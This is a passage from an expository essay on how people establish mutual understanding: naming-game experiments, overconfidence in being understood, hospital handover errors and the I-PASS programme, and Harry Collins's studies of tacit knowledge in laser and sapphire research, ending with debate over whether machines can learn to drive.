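The newcomer who had been at the table and the one who had been in the next room had the same information, and the director knew it. The one in the next room had even seen which figure the director meant each time, which the first matcher had not. Yet directors spent almost twice as long on the first round with the newcomer from the next room as with the one from the table, and used fewer definite phrases. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark concluded that information alone isn't enough. The director also needs reason to think the other person was following, and he has better reason if she was sitting beside him and could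 have shown that she was lost.

Each condition had only eight groups, and the researchers ran the conditions as separate experiments. The groups who used the monitor came from a different university. This probably matters little, because all four sets of directors had worked equally fast with their first partners. But the difference in words between the table and the next room was only borderline, so the conclusion depends more on the times and the choice of phrases.

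### Shapes that the partners never discussed

A pact that is specific to one partner may still extend to new things. Ji and her colleagues tested this with a collection of more than 1,000 tangrams. They recruited 163 pairs and analysed the 151 that completed the game properly.

Each person first described 20 figures alone. The partners then played a naming game with ten new figures, each of which resembled two of the original 20. Five of the new figures came up in every round, and the other five came up only once. Finally, the partners described the original 20 figures for each other, without feedback or a chance to ask questions. The experiment tested whether partners who had settled on "man" for one figure would then both see a man in a similar figure they had never talked about.

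Partners described the undiscussed figures somewhat more alike after the game than before it. The more one of these figures looked like one they had discussed, the closer their description of it was to what they had said in the game. This counts against the idea that a pact works like a person's name, which applies to one individual and not to others who look similar.

The effect was small, though. Similarity between the partners' descriptions rose by about 0.03 on a measure that reaches 1 when two descriptions match completely. It also rose for figures that resembled those the partners had discussed only once. The rise seemed larger for figures that resembled the repeated ones, but the two statistical tests gave different levels of confidence in this difference. Some of the increase may have come from general practice, or from writing for a partner instead of alone.

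### Fast, but for a narrow purpose

In the naming game, people can quickly develop an understanding they don't have to spell out. In the 1992 study, the average time for a round with the first matcher fell from 340 seconds in the first round to 98 in the third and 49 in the sixth.

But the game makes agreement easier than it is in most conversations about a marriage, a diagnosis or a piece of work. Both players have the same 12 pictures, and they go through them again and again. They know there is a right answer, and they soon learn whether they have found it. They also have nothing to gain by misunderstanding each other.

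The players also had a reason to check carefully, because they had to place every card correctly. In other conversations, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out, listeners often don't ask about what they haven't understood. A speaker who says "I just found the keys" clearly thinks the listener will know which keys he means. If she asks "which keys?", she may offend him or look foolish, so she may say nothing and hope that it becomes clear later. The low error rate in the naming game therefore doesn't show how often people overestimate their success in ordinary conversation.

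Whether this understanding carries over depends on what changes. A name works again with the same partner, and to a small extent for similar figures. With a new partner, the director has to repeat most of the work of agreeing on names, even though the figures and the goal are the same and many of the old names would make some sense to that person.

### Do speakers think about their partners at all?

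The explanations so far assume that speakers keep track of what their partners know. Some psychologists think that simpler processes can explain much of how partners come to use the same names. One is *priming*, in which hearing or saying a word makes it easier to use again soon afterwards. Pickering and Garrod (2004) built a theory of dialogue largely on automatic processes of this kind. If each partner's words prime the other's, two people can end up with the same names without either considering what the other believes.

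Priming probably helps partners to converge, but it doesn't easily explain what happens when the matcher changes. The director has just said "ice skater" several times, so the phrase should come to mind easily whoever the matcher is. But directors almost entirely stopped using such phrases with a newcomer who knew nothing. Priming also doesn't explain why people shorten their descriptions less for a tape recorder, since they repeat themselves there too.

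Ordinary memory is a stronger alternative explanation. The director learned to say "ice skater" while working with his first partner, so her presence reminds him of the phrase, while a stranger's does not. The names would then be specific to a partner even though the director never works out what anyone knows. Memory could even explain why the newcomer at the director's table did so well, since she was in view while he was learning the names and the newcomer in the next room wasn't.

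One result from the same experiment is harder for this account to explain. Directors could see neither the newcomer who sat behind them nor the one who watched on a monitor, so neither newcomer should have become much of a reminder. But directors used about 46 words per figure with the first and 23 with the second. The obvious difference is that they knew the second had seen the figures.

Directors thus seem to use at least some knowledge of what their partners have seen. Memory may supply most of this knowledge, so they don't necessarily work it out afresh for every phrase. Barr (2025), in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension*, discusses a similar problem for listeners, who sometimes see things that the speaker can't and have to ignore them to understand what the speaker means. Their own knowledge can interfere even when they are well aware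 that the speaker doesn't share it.

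## Couples, friends and doctors who overestimate how well they are understood

Players in the naming game found out after each round which figures they had got wrong. In everyday life, people rarely get this feedback and have to judge for themselves whether the other person has understood. Speakers and listeners usually overestimate how often they have understood each other, which psychologists call the *illusion of understanding*.

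### Married couples and strangers

Couples who have been married for years might seem the least likely to make this mistake. Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2011), in *The closeness-communication bias*, tested 24 of them, married for 14.4 years on average. Two couples at a time sat in a circle, facing away from one another, and took turns as the speaker. The speaker got ten ambiguous phrases with four possible meanings each, one of them marked. "What have you been up to?", for example, could express any of these:

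- irritation that the other person is late
- interest in how they are
- suspicion that they are having an affair
- a playful guess that they are planning a surprise party

The speaker said each phrase and tried to convey the marked meaning through tone of voice. The speaker's spouse and the two strangers each picked one of the four meanings, and the speaker then guessed how many of the ten each listener had got right.

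All the listeners did better than the 2.5 out of ten expected from guessing, but spouses did no better than strangers, as far as the researchers could tell. Speakers had expected their spouses to do clearly better. On a scale from 0 to 10, their average confidence that they had been understood was 6.3 for their spouse and 5.0 for the strangers. Listeners were also more confident with their spouse (6.2) than with strangers (5.2). Neither the speakers' nor the listeners' confidence was related to how well they had done.

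The researchers found much the same with 60 students who came in pairs of friends. Speakers expected friends to do much better than strangers. Friends did only slightly better, and the difference could be due to chance. Savitsky and his colleagues call this the *closeness-communication bias*: people overestimate how well they communicate, especially with people they are close to.

Marriage may still help people understand each other despite this result. The married couples took part in only 12 sessions, too few to rule out a modest advantage for spouses. The game also kept spouses from using most of what they know about each other. A man whose wife has never been jealous would normally rule out the affair as her meaning, but here the experimenters had chosen the meaning, so his knowledge of her was useless or even misleading. Rauers (2011), in *With a Little Help From My Spouse*, points out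 that shared experience can help familiar partners interpret each other.

Savitsky and his colleagues agree that closeness can help. A chef and a sous-chef may need only a raised eyebrow to communicate, because they share a kitchen and the eyebrow could mean only a few things. Trouble starts when two people assume that understanding each other in one area will help them in another. In the game, closeness made people more confident that they understood each other but did little to improve their understanding.

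### The toy mouse

Savitsky and his colleagues also looked for the bias in listeners following simple instructions. A director and a matcher sat on opposite sides of a grid with 16 slots. The matcher could see into all of them, but five were covered on the director's side. The director told the matcher which objects to move. In a typical trial, the director said "the mouse", meaning a computer mouse they could both see, while a covered slot held a toy mouse that only the matcher could see.

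The matcher had put the toy mouse in its slot herself and had practised in the director's role, and the experimenter had told her that the director would never ask for a hidden object. Even so, matchers grabbed and moved the hidden object on 15% of trials when the director was a stranger and on 24% when he was a friend.

The researchers recorded where the matchers looked. They glanced at the toy mouse about equally often with a friend (63%) and a stranger (65%), but with a friend they took longer to get from there to the right object. Savitsky and his colleagues explain this with a process in two steps:

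1. The listener first interprets the words from her own point of view. She can see two mice, so she considers both.
2. She then corrects for what the speaker can't see. This takes effort, and she may do it slowly or not at all.

According to this *egocentric-default account*, people skimp on the second step with a friend because they assume the friend sees things as they do. Children may do the same. In a similar game, described on the University of Konstanz's page *Closeness-communication bias*, children had to fetch things from a shelf. They picked more objects that their partner couldn't see when the partner was their parent than when it was an unfamiliar research assistant.

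The account applies to speakers too. Someone who says "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", meaning that the man is on the bicycle, hears a clear pause after "woman" that the listener may not notice. She already knows who is on the bicycle, so the sentence sounds clearer to her than it is.

### Did the directors say enough?

The directors in the mouse experiment read their key instructions from a script, and people might not naturally talk that way. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018), in *The division of labor in communication*, point out that a director who sees covered slots knows they may hold something similar to the object she means. They compare her to someone pointing out a dog in a busy park, who may say "the little terrier with the blue collar" even if she can see only one dog, because the listener may see others.

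Suppose the director thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a covered slot holds another mouse. If she says "the mouse", and the matcher chooses at random whenever there are two, he will go wrong one time in ten. She can avoid this by adding the word "computer". In the model that Hawkins and his colleagues use, a speaker is more likely to choose an utterance *u* for an object *o* when this quantity is high:

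α log P(*o* | *u*) − cost(*u*)

P(*o* | *u*) is the probability that a listener who takes *u* literally will pick *o*, cost(*u*) is the effort of saying it, and α sets how much accuracy matters relative to effort. A speaker who can't see everything has to average over what might be hidden, so longer descriptions are worth the effort more often.

Their first experiment confirmed this. Directors gave more informative descriptions when some slots were covered than when none were. In the second experiment, the researchers repeated an earlier hidden-object study and found that its scripted instructions were less informative than what directors said when they could choose their own words. Matchers who heard the scripts made fewer mistakes as the game went on, apparently because they learned that this director wouldn't help much.

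So a matcher who reaches for the toy mouse may understand the director's point of view but rely on the director to prevent confusion, which is usually sensible. This can't be the whole reason friends did worse than strangers, since the directors used the same script with both. But matchers may expect more help from a friend and so check less for themselves.

### Listeners who don't know the language

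In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, Lau and colleagues (2022) adapted 12 of the ambiguous phrases from the couples' game and translated them into Chinese. They recruited 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers, most of them in Beijing, and each pair sat back to back. After each phrase, the speaker and the listener each said whether they thought the listener had picked the right meaning. Both had an incentive to succeed.

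Listeners picked the right meaning 44% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Speakers thought listeners had picked it 70% of the time, and the listeners themselves thought 85%. When listeners believed they were right, they were wrong 54% of the time. Their confidence was only weakly related to whether they had understood, with an average correlation of 0.17.

The speakers also thought that someone who knew no Chinese would pick the right meaning from a recording half the time. When 120 Americans who knew no Chinese heard the recordings, they were right 35% of the time and believed they were right 65% of the time.

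The Americans had some basis for their confidence. They could see the phrases and their possible meanings in English, so they only had to judge the tone of voice, which carries some information across languages. But they greatly overestimated how much they could tell from it.

Lau and her colleagues wondered whether a more similar language would make the illusion stronger or weaker. Ren, Grant and Keysar tested this in *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), using recordings in Spanish and in a Chinese dialect from northern Jiangsu. Again, the listeners saw the phrases in their own language. The table shows the results of both studies.

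| Listeners' native language | Language they heard | Right | Believed they were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | Mandarin | 44% | 85% |
| English | Mandarin | 35% | 65% |
| Spanish | Spanish | 42% | 89% |
| Italian | Spanish | 40% | 80% |
| Italian | Jiangsu dialect | 26% | 54% |
| Mandarin | Jiangsu dialect | 30% | 83% |
| Mandarin | Spanish | 32% | 77% |

Italians overestimated their understanding by about 40 percentage points with Spanish and 28 with the Chinese dialect. Mandarin speakers overestimated theirs by 53 points with the dialect and 45 with Spanish, although they were no better at understanding the dialect. Listeners were more confident with the related language, which could statistically account for the larger overestimate. A related language thus increased overestimation much as a spouse did.

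However, closeness has a fairly small effect compared with the differences between groups of listeners. Mandarin speakers overestimated their understanding of Spanish, an unrelated language, by more than Italians did. The Italians were also almost as accurate with Spanish as the Spaniards were. Since knowing Spanish hardly helped, the phrases probably gave listeners few clues beyond tone of voice, and even a perfect listener might not have got much more than half of them right.

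The way the researchers asked the question may also inflate the gap. A listener who correctly thinks each of her choices is 60% likely to be right will answer "yes" all 12 times but get only about seven right, so a count of her answers will suggest that she badly overestimated herself. This can't explain the whole gap, because Lau's Mandarin-speaking listeners were right less than half the time when they said yes, and speakers in the couples' experiment still guessed too high when they estimated a total out of ten.

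### People who overhear and know the answer

If speakers overestimate their success only because they know what they mean, anyone else who knows it should make the same mistake. Keysar and Henly (2002) tested this in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*. In their study, 40 pairs of speakers and listeners used 16 sentences such as "Angela killed the man with the gun", where either Angela or the man may have the gun. Keysar and Henly then told 37 other people what each speaker had meant, played them the recordings, and asked whether the listener had understood.

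According to the student newspaper Chicago Maroon, listeners understood 61% of the sentences, while speakers thought listeners had understood 72%. The overhearers estimated 56%, if anything a little too low. They knew the intended meaning too, so that knowledge is not enough to produce the illusion, and something about speaking must add to it.

Keysar and Henly suggested several possible reasons why speakers overestimate how well they are understood. Speaking takes mental effort, which leaves less for judging whether the listener has understood. Speakers know which pauses and stresses they put in and may assume that these made their meaning clear. They may also feel in control of the outcome, like people who think a lottery ticket is more likely to win because they picked the numbers.

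The university's own report of the study, Schonwlad's *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, gives some support to the second idea. Speakers overestimated more when the sentence could be read in two ways than when a single word had two meanings. A pause can help show who has the gun, but not whether "letter" means a letter of the alphabet or one in the post, and speakers seemed to realise this.

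Both reports also state that when speakers thought they had got through, they were wrong 46% of the time. This doesn't fit the other figures. They do fit if 46% is the share of *misunderstandings* that speakers took for successes, and 12%, which Schonwlad also reports, is the share of successes they took for failures:

0.46 × 39% + 0.88 × 61% ≈ 72%

On this reading, speakers had been misunderstood in about a quarter of the cases where they thought they had succeeded, rather than in nearly half. They still overestimated how well they were understood, but by less than the news reports suggested.

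The egocentric account has an even harder time explaining why listeners overestimate themselves. They don't know the intended meaning, yet in Lau's experiment they overestimated themselves more than speakers did. Ren and her colleagues suggest that once listeners settle on one meaning, they don't think enough about the other three. The egocentric account explains some errors well, such as grabbing the toy mouse, but the illusion probably has several causes.

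### Would it help if they could talk?

The most serious objection to applying the results with ambiguous phrases to ordinary conversation is that in nearly all the experiments, the listener couldn't ask "Do you mean you're annoyed?", as people normally can. In the naming game, partners who could talk freely and clear up misunderstandings made very few mistakes.

Lau and her colleagues accept much of it. They say their results apply directly to emails, voicemails, lectures and other messages that get no immediate reply, and only tentatively to conversation. *The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting* (2021) notes that people predict more accurately what others feel or want by asking them than by imagining it.

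But people ask for clarification only if they suspect that something is wrong. In Lau's experiment with Mandarin-speaking pairs, both partners thought they had succeeded 61% of the time, and in 48% of those cases they were both mistaken. So in about 29% of all attempts, or roughly half of the failures, neither partner would have had a reason to ask. In the other half of the failures, at least one partner had doubts, and a question might have cleared up the misunderstanding.

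Talking face to face might also give people more reason to doubt that they have been understood, because they can see when a listener looks puzzled. These speakers and listeners sat back to back. Speakers believed they had succeeded in 70% of cases and listeners in 85%. If the two judgements were unrelated, both partners would believe it in about 60% of cases, and the actual figure was 61%. The speakers therefore had almost no idea which phrases their listeners were unsure about.

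But feedback can also go wrong. Lau and her colleagues describe a man named Y. Bassok who called a travel agent to book a ticket. When she asked for his first initial and last name, he said "Y", and she answered, "Because we need it for the reservation." He explained that Y was his initial and spelled out his surname. The ticket she sent was made out to Y. Bass, apparently because she had heard the last two letters as "OK".

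Lau and her colleagues add that researchers who study repair in conversation rarely check whether the partners ended up with the right meaning. To check, they need a conversation with a purpose in which both people can talk, such as those that happen every day in hospitals, and they then need to ask each person separately what got across.

### Handing over patients

When a doctor's shift ends, she tells the next doctor about the patients. Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010), in *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, studied these handovers among first-year doctors in a children's hospital at the University of Chicago. They asked the outgoing doctor what the incoming one would name as the most important information about each patient, and why it mattered. Then they asked the incoming doctor what it was. The doctors could look at their written notes during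 the 52 interviews, which covered 72 patients.

When doctors handed over patients, the outgoing doctor failed to convey the most important item of information about a patient in 60% of cases, but believed they had conveyed it. The outgoing and incoming doctors also disagreed about the reasons for 60% of the items, yet both rated the handovers highly.

The doctors had better conditions for handing off patients than many hospitals provide. According to UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010), they talked face to face for 10 to 15 minutes in a room set aside for the purpose, with more experienced physicians supervising. A lack of back-and-forth therefore can't explain this result.

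Chang and her colleagues arrived at the 60% by counting an item as lost if the incoming doctor didn't name it as important, even if he had heard and remembered it but thought something else mattered more. They didn't measure whether any patient came to harm. The figure shows that the two doctors often had different ideas of what they had agreed was important, which is a failure of common ground, but it doesn't mean that 60% of vital facts disappeared.

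Doctors successfully passed on 65% of tasks and 69% of advice about what to do if something happened, but only 38% of plain facts about the patient. This is probably because an instruction like "if the fever comes back, take a blood sample" shows why it was mentioned, whereas "she had a fever yesterday" leaves the incoming doctor to work out what it implies. The outgoing doctor may not think to explain because the implication is obvious to them.

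### A fixed procedure instead of intuition

If doctors can't tell when they have been clear, they could follow a procedure that doesn't depend on their being able to tell. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, tested one called I-PASS in nine children's hospital programmes in the United States and Canada. Its name lists what every handover should contain:

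- **I**llness severity
- **P**atient summary
- **A**ction list
- **S**ituation awareness and contingency plans, meaning what may go wrong and what to do then
- **S**ynthesis by receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back

The last item requires grounding even when the incoming doctor has no doubts. The contingency plans are the kind of information that doctors passed on most successfully in Chang's study.

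At each site, the researchers recorded errors for six months, introduced the programme over the next six, then recorded errors for another six months at the same time of year as the first. Nurses searched the records of 10,740 admissions for possible errors. Two physicians then classified each possible error without knowing whether it came from before or after the change.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
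|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Harm caused by errors | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm from treatment without any error | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Errors with medication | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Medical errors fell by 23%, and the harm they caused fell by 30%. The changes in medication errors and in harm not caused by errors were small enough to be due to chance. Doctors included more of the required information in both spoken and written handovers, but the spoken ones took only 2.5 minutes per patient, up from 2.4.

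The hospitals were not randomly assigned to use I-PASS, so something else that changed over the same period may have reduced the errors. Starmer and her colleagues think this unlikely, because handovers improved at the same time and harm that better communication couldn't prevent stayed about the same. But errors did not fall significantly at three of the nine sites, although handovers improved there too, which makes their case less strong. At one of these three, the error rate rose from 22.1 to 26.0, possibly by chance.

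Errors in taking a patient's history or examining the patient fell from 43 to zero. Better handovers might prevent many such errors, but a drop to zero suggests that staff may have begun to record or classify them differently.

I-PASS also involved much more than a checklist. The doctors attended a two-hour workshop and practised in role play, senior staff observed them and gave feedback, and the hospitals ran a campaign with posters. Nobody can tell from this trial how much the five items would have achieved alone. The procedure requires a patient summary but doesn't specify which facts belong in it.

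That part still seems to take experience. *Content counts, but context makes the difference in developing expertise* reports on interviews with 35 doctors in training at three American veterans' hospitals. Many had received formal teaching but felt only partly prepared when they started. They thought they had learned most from practice, such as by working nights and finding out what they had needed to be told. The skills they considered critical included picking out the relevant information and anticipating what might happen. A procedure can remind a doctor to do these things, but she still has to know how to do them.

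### What happened after the trial

I-PASS spread widely, and AHRQ PSNet, an American government website on patient safety, calls it the gold standard for handovers. Later studies mostly confirm that it changes what doctors tell each other. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) analysed 705 written handovers and found that eight of nine elements were still better 18 months after the programme began. But they found no significant change in hospital readmissions or in complications such as urinary infections. These outcomes may be too rare, or depend on too many other things, for better handovers to make a visible difference.

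The programme can also work in hospitals with far fewer resources. Every element of the handover improved at a teaching hospital in Sudan, despite shortages of supplies and scattered patient records, according to *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* describes the programme's benefits for doctors in training as clear, but treats its long-term use by experienced physicians as an open question.

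According to *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*, the main difficulty is getting people to keep following the procedure. In one hospital study it cites, an electronic form raised compliance among trainees from 73% to 96%. Without such support, doctors can follow the format and still leave out important information.

In *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents*, senior trainees watched 38 face-to-face handovers among children's doctors who were using the I-PASS handover procedure and could ask each other questions. The doctors departed from the procedure in half of the handovers. Ten handovers included incorrect information about a patient, and 12 had problems with contingency planning. Two-thirds of the doctors said they were very or fairly confident in their handovers.

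## Laboratories trying to copy a laser from written instructions

The doctors who handed over patients worked in the same hospital and could ask each other questions, but scientists who want to repeat another laboratory's experiment often start with only a published article. The British sociologist Harry Collins spent much of his career visiting laboratories and asking questions to find out how much such articles help.

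### A laser that nobody built from the papers

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed a new kind of gas laser as it spread from Canada to Britain. Physicists in the late 1960s wanted to make gas lasers more powerful by raising the pressure of the gas. But at high pressure the electric current tends to jump through the gas in a spark-like arc instead of spreading evenly. In 1968 a Canadian defence laboratory solved this by sending very short pulses of current across the laser instead of along it, so that an arc had no time to form. The laboratory announced the device in early 1970, after two years of military secrecy. Physicists soon called it the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric".

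In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories, two belonging to the government and five to universities, that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anybody who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. Collins interviewed the laboratories' members, toured the laboratories, and later visited the North American ones they had learned from. The laser suited his purpose because whether it worked was a clear test of whether the knowledge had been passed on.

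Most of the British scientists first heard of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970. A full article followed in June, and after that about 13 papers citing it appeared every three months. Some scientists also had drafts and internal reports. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build a TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or sent someone to work there for a while.

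The contact had to be with someone who had built the laser. Scientists told Collins about two failed attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built one himself.

### What the papers left out

The builders needed to know how precisely to shape the electrodes, the metal parts that the current passes between. The laboratory that had developed one model supplied equations for their shape and gave the impression that they had to be cut very precisely. One British laboratory found this impossible. Meanwhile, another had made the electrodes roughly, with templates and a file, and an American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both of these lasers worked well. The equations were correct, but nobody had mentioned that the exact shape hardly mattered. Collins thought that talking to each other could have saved the laboratories perhaps six months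 and £2,000.

Sometimes the experts didn't know what mattered either. A Canadian scientist realised from earlier experience that another laboratory's laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer that people had considered insignificant. One developer had four conflicting theories of how his laser worked. A British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, but gave up when they couldn't get it to run or work out why it wouldn't.

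But laboratories also withheld some information deliberately. One of the Canadians told Collins that an article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. Laboratories let visitors look around and answered their questions, but often volunteered nothing. University departments feared that larger rivals would take their ideas. Even after Collins told them who else was working on the laser, they made no new contacts.

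The study therefore can't show how much a complete and honest article would have achieved. Collins knew of one that came close, with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making the cutting tool. An American laboratory was trying to follow it, but had begun by phoning the authors to check the measurements. Collins didn't yet know whether the attempt would succeed. In a later book, which Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge* quotes at length, he wrote that scientists who relied only on papers failed, even though some papers were as detailed as this one.

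Attempts to build the laser often failed even after a visit, and led to more visits and phone calls. Collins did not claim that personal contact was strictly necessary, since a laboratory could always reinvent the laser. The British defence laboratory and a French one had come close, developing a more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians. He also admitted that he had picked a field where the problem was easy to see, because the technique was so new that scientists had learned little of what it required when they were students.

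### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, described a slower case, in which physicists tried to measure the *quality factor*, or Q, of sapphire crystals. Q indicates how slowly an object stops vibrating, so a bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. Physicists wanted a material with a very high Q for the mirrors in detectors of gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space.

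For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values for sapphire of up to 400 million. Groups in Glasgow, at Caltech and Stanford, and in Perth, Australia, tried to match them. Until the summer of 1999, nobody outside Moscow had measured a value above about 50 million, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian numbers.

In the experiment, a physicist hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating, and uses a laser to measure how the vibration fades. Energy can leak into the thread, the clamp that holds it, or the remaining air, so almost any mistake makes the sapphire seem worse than it is.

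In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. Soon afterwards a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high value. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging it but got no higher than about 20 million. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and found that the crystal wasn't as good as he had said.

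The Glasgow scientists believed him because they had watched him work and seen his predictions come true. An outsider might have taken what he said for an excuse. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and they spent 90 hours in the laboratory in one week. This time they measured more than 100 million.

They got a similar result with sapphire grown in America, which suggests that the first result wasn't just due to a better crystal. One of the Glasgow group then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. So the skill also worked in a new place, at least when used by someone who had learned it in person.

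Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, a working paper that preceded the article, gives a detailed account of what the Glasgow group learned from watching Checkhov:

- **The thread.** They had been using steel piano wire. He used very fine Chinese silk.
- **Its length.** He kept the thread as short as possible, so that it was less likely to vibrate at the same frequency as the crystal and take energy from it. A diagram in the Russians' own book showed a short thread, but readers could easily take it for a rough sketch.
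- **The vacuum.** They had pumped out air for about two and a half hours before each run. He took half as long, because a poorer vacuum was good enough for most trials.
- **The grease.** The book mentioned that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal. It did not explain how much to use. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow scientists found that some people's skin worked better than others', and their notebook recorded a change from "George-grease back to Fred-grease".
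- **Patience.** After getting the same value several times in a morning, they had been tempted to accept it. He would continue for days, making tiny changes.

Most of this is easy to write down, as the list shows. The Russians could have told other groups years earlier to use a short silk thread, if they had known others were using long steel ones. The right amount of grease is harder to describe. One of the Glasgow scientists judged it by the look of the band the thread left on the crystal, and could tell Collins only that there was "a feel for what's enough".

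Scientists could also succeed without working side by side. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently repeated the Russian result, using tungsten wire. Trial and error can evidently replace a visit if scientists have enough time and believe that the result is real. The visits gave the Glasgow group that belief, and so a reason to keep trying, before it had a single good measurement.

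Collins thought articles could give readers some of the same encouragement by stating how hard an experiment had been. He imagined a note explaining that the first success took 17 months and about 165 attempts, and that a new sample still takes around seven attempts. A reader who had failed 20 times would then know not to give up.

### Five ways for knowledge to stay unsaid

Collins used the sapphire study to distinguish five kinds of knowledge that people can pick up from a visit but not from an article. The table gives examples from both of his studies where they fit.

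| Kind | Why it stays unsaid | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert wants to keep a trick secret, or the journal has no room for it | Laser builders who answered questions but volunteered nothing |
| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't realise what the learner needs to hear, and the learner doesn't know what to ask | The length of the thread |
| Ostensive | Words and pictures can't convey it, but showing can | The right amount of grease |
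| Unrecognised | The expert doesn't know that it matters | The transformer in the laser |
| Uncognised or uncognisable | People do it without knowing how, and may never be able to find out | Forming a sentence in one's native language |

The second kind also explains much of what went wrong in the hospital handovers, where doctors didn't mention what a fact implied because it was obvious to them.

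These difficulties have different remedies. Scientists can overcome concealment by being frank, and mismatched salience by watching each other work. Further research can reveal that an unnoticed step matters, and then someone can write it down. A manufacturer can also build the difficult part into a device, so that users no longer need the skill. Only for the last kind of knowledge might none of these remedies work. The Moscow and Glasgow groups needed two summers to exchange the easier kinds. Collins found no sign that they had exchanged any of the last kind, since both already shared the general language of science.

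### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell applies to grease, bicycles and grammar. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what stops people from putting it into words.

*Relational* tacit knowledge stays unspoken because of how people relate to each other. They keep secrets, or don't realise what someone else needs to know. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins's reply to two reviewers of the book, describes it as tacit "for no deep reason" and says that much of what the laser builders learned was of this kind. People could therefore have written down much of the knowledge in his most famous example, but not all of it, because nobody knows in advance which detail a particular reader will lack.

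*Somatic* tacit knowledge, such as knowing how to balance on a bicycle, is in the body. Polanyi gave instructions for balancing, but no rider can think fast enough to follow them, so people have to practise. Collins regards this as a limitation of human brains and bodies. A machine with a quick enough processor could follow the instructions.

*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society. To cross a junction safely, a cyclist has to make eye contact with drivers without provoking them, and how to do this differs between Amsterdam and Delhi. Language is Collins's main example. In a passage that Knowledge Problem (2010) quotes, he wrote that individuals can only "borrow" such knowledge, because speakers as a group decide how their language develops.

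The same activity often requires all three. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, for example, but Collins thinks that judging how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable takes collective knowledge. He argues as follows that machines can't have this kind:

1. A society decides what counts as correct or appropriate, and keeps changing its mind.
2. People keep up by living among others, and no one can fully explain how they do it.
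3. Engineers therefore can't write this ability down as rules or build a mechanism that reproduces it.
4. Machines don't take part in social life, so they can't acquire it the way people do either.

Collins wrote that people can't spell out collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee", but he allowed that some genius might explain it tomorrow.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. A machine may need to live in a society, or it may only need enough evidence of how its members behave. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) gives a reason to suspect that evidence is enough. It argues that Collins confuses "collective" with "social". People learn conventions from each other, but this doesn't show that the group knows anything beyond what its members know. If each person has habits that fit other people's, a machine that observed enough people might develop habits that fit too.

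The philosopher Charles Lowney objected to the other half of the division when he reviewed Collins's book in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011). He thought Collins was too quick to treat bodily skill as mechanical. A martial artist's body can respond well to a strike it has never met, which seems to require some creativity even though there is no social convention to interpret.

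### Driving as a test

Driving requires both a trained body and an understanding of other people, so it became a test case for what computers could do. *The Rise of the Machine* (Lowney, 2026) describes two predictions about it. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, claimed that computers could never drive, because they need explicit instructions and nobody can turn a skilled driver's ability into instructions. In his account, learners pass through five stages and rely on rules mainly at the beginning. Collins thought a machine could acquire the bodily skill but would never drive through traffic to a destination, because traffic is social.

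Based on the same book, Commoncog attributes to Collins the weaker prediction that machines may learn to drive but won't adapt to the habits of another country the way human visitors soon do.

The stronger predictions were wrong. Self-driving cars now drive through traffic to a set destination, as Lowney notes. The American company Waymo carries passengers in several cities, and its cars are involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to its own analyses.

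Dreyfus may still have been right that nobody can write down everything a skilled driver knows. Engineers no longer have to, because they can train *neural networks*, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of very many connections. Lowney points out that even the developers can't easily tell what the connections in the middle of such a network are doing. So a car can learn a skill that is still almost as hard to put into words as before.

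"It cannot be written down" and "a machine cannot learn it" are thus different claims. The physicists took months or years, and usually needed personal contact, to pass on knowledge that they could mostly have written down. Driverless cars have learned to do something that people could never fully write down. (Collins would describe the cars differently. He counts building a machine that performs a task as one way of making the knowledge explicit, since people can analyse how the machine works. Lowney disagrees.)

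Collins's weaker prediction is harder to judge. It depends on how a car copes with a social situation it hasn't met before. Waymo has recalled its software several times to correct mistakes its cars made on the road, but human drivers make mistakes too, so the recalls don't settle the question.

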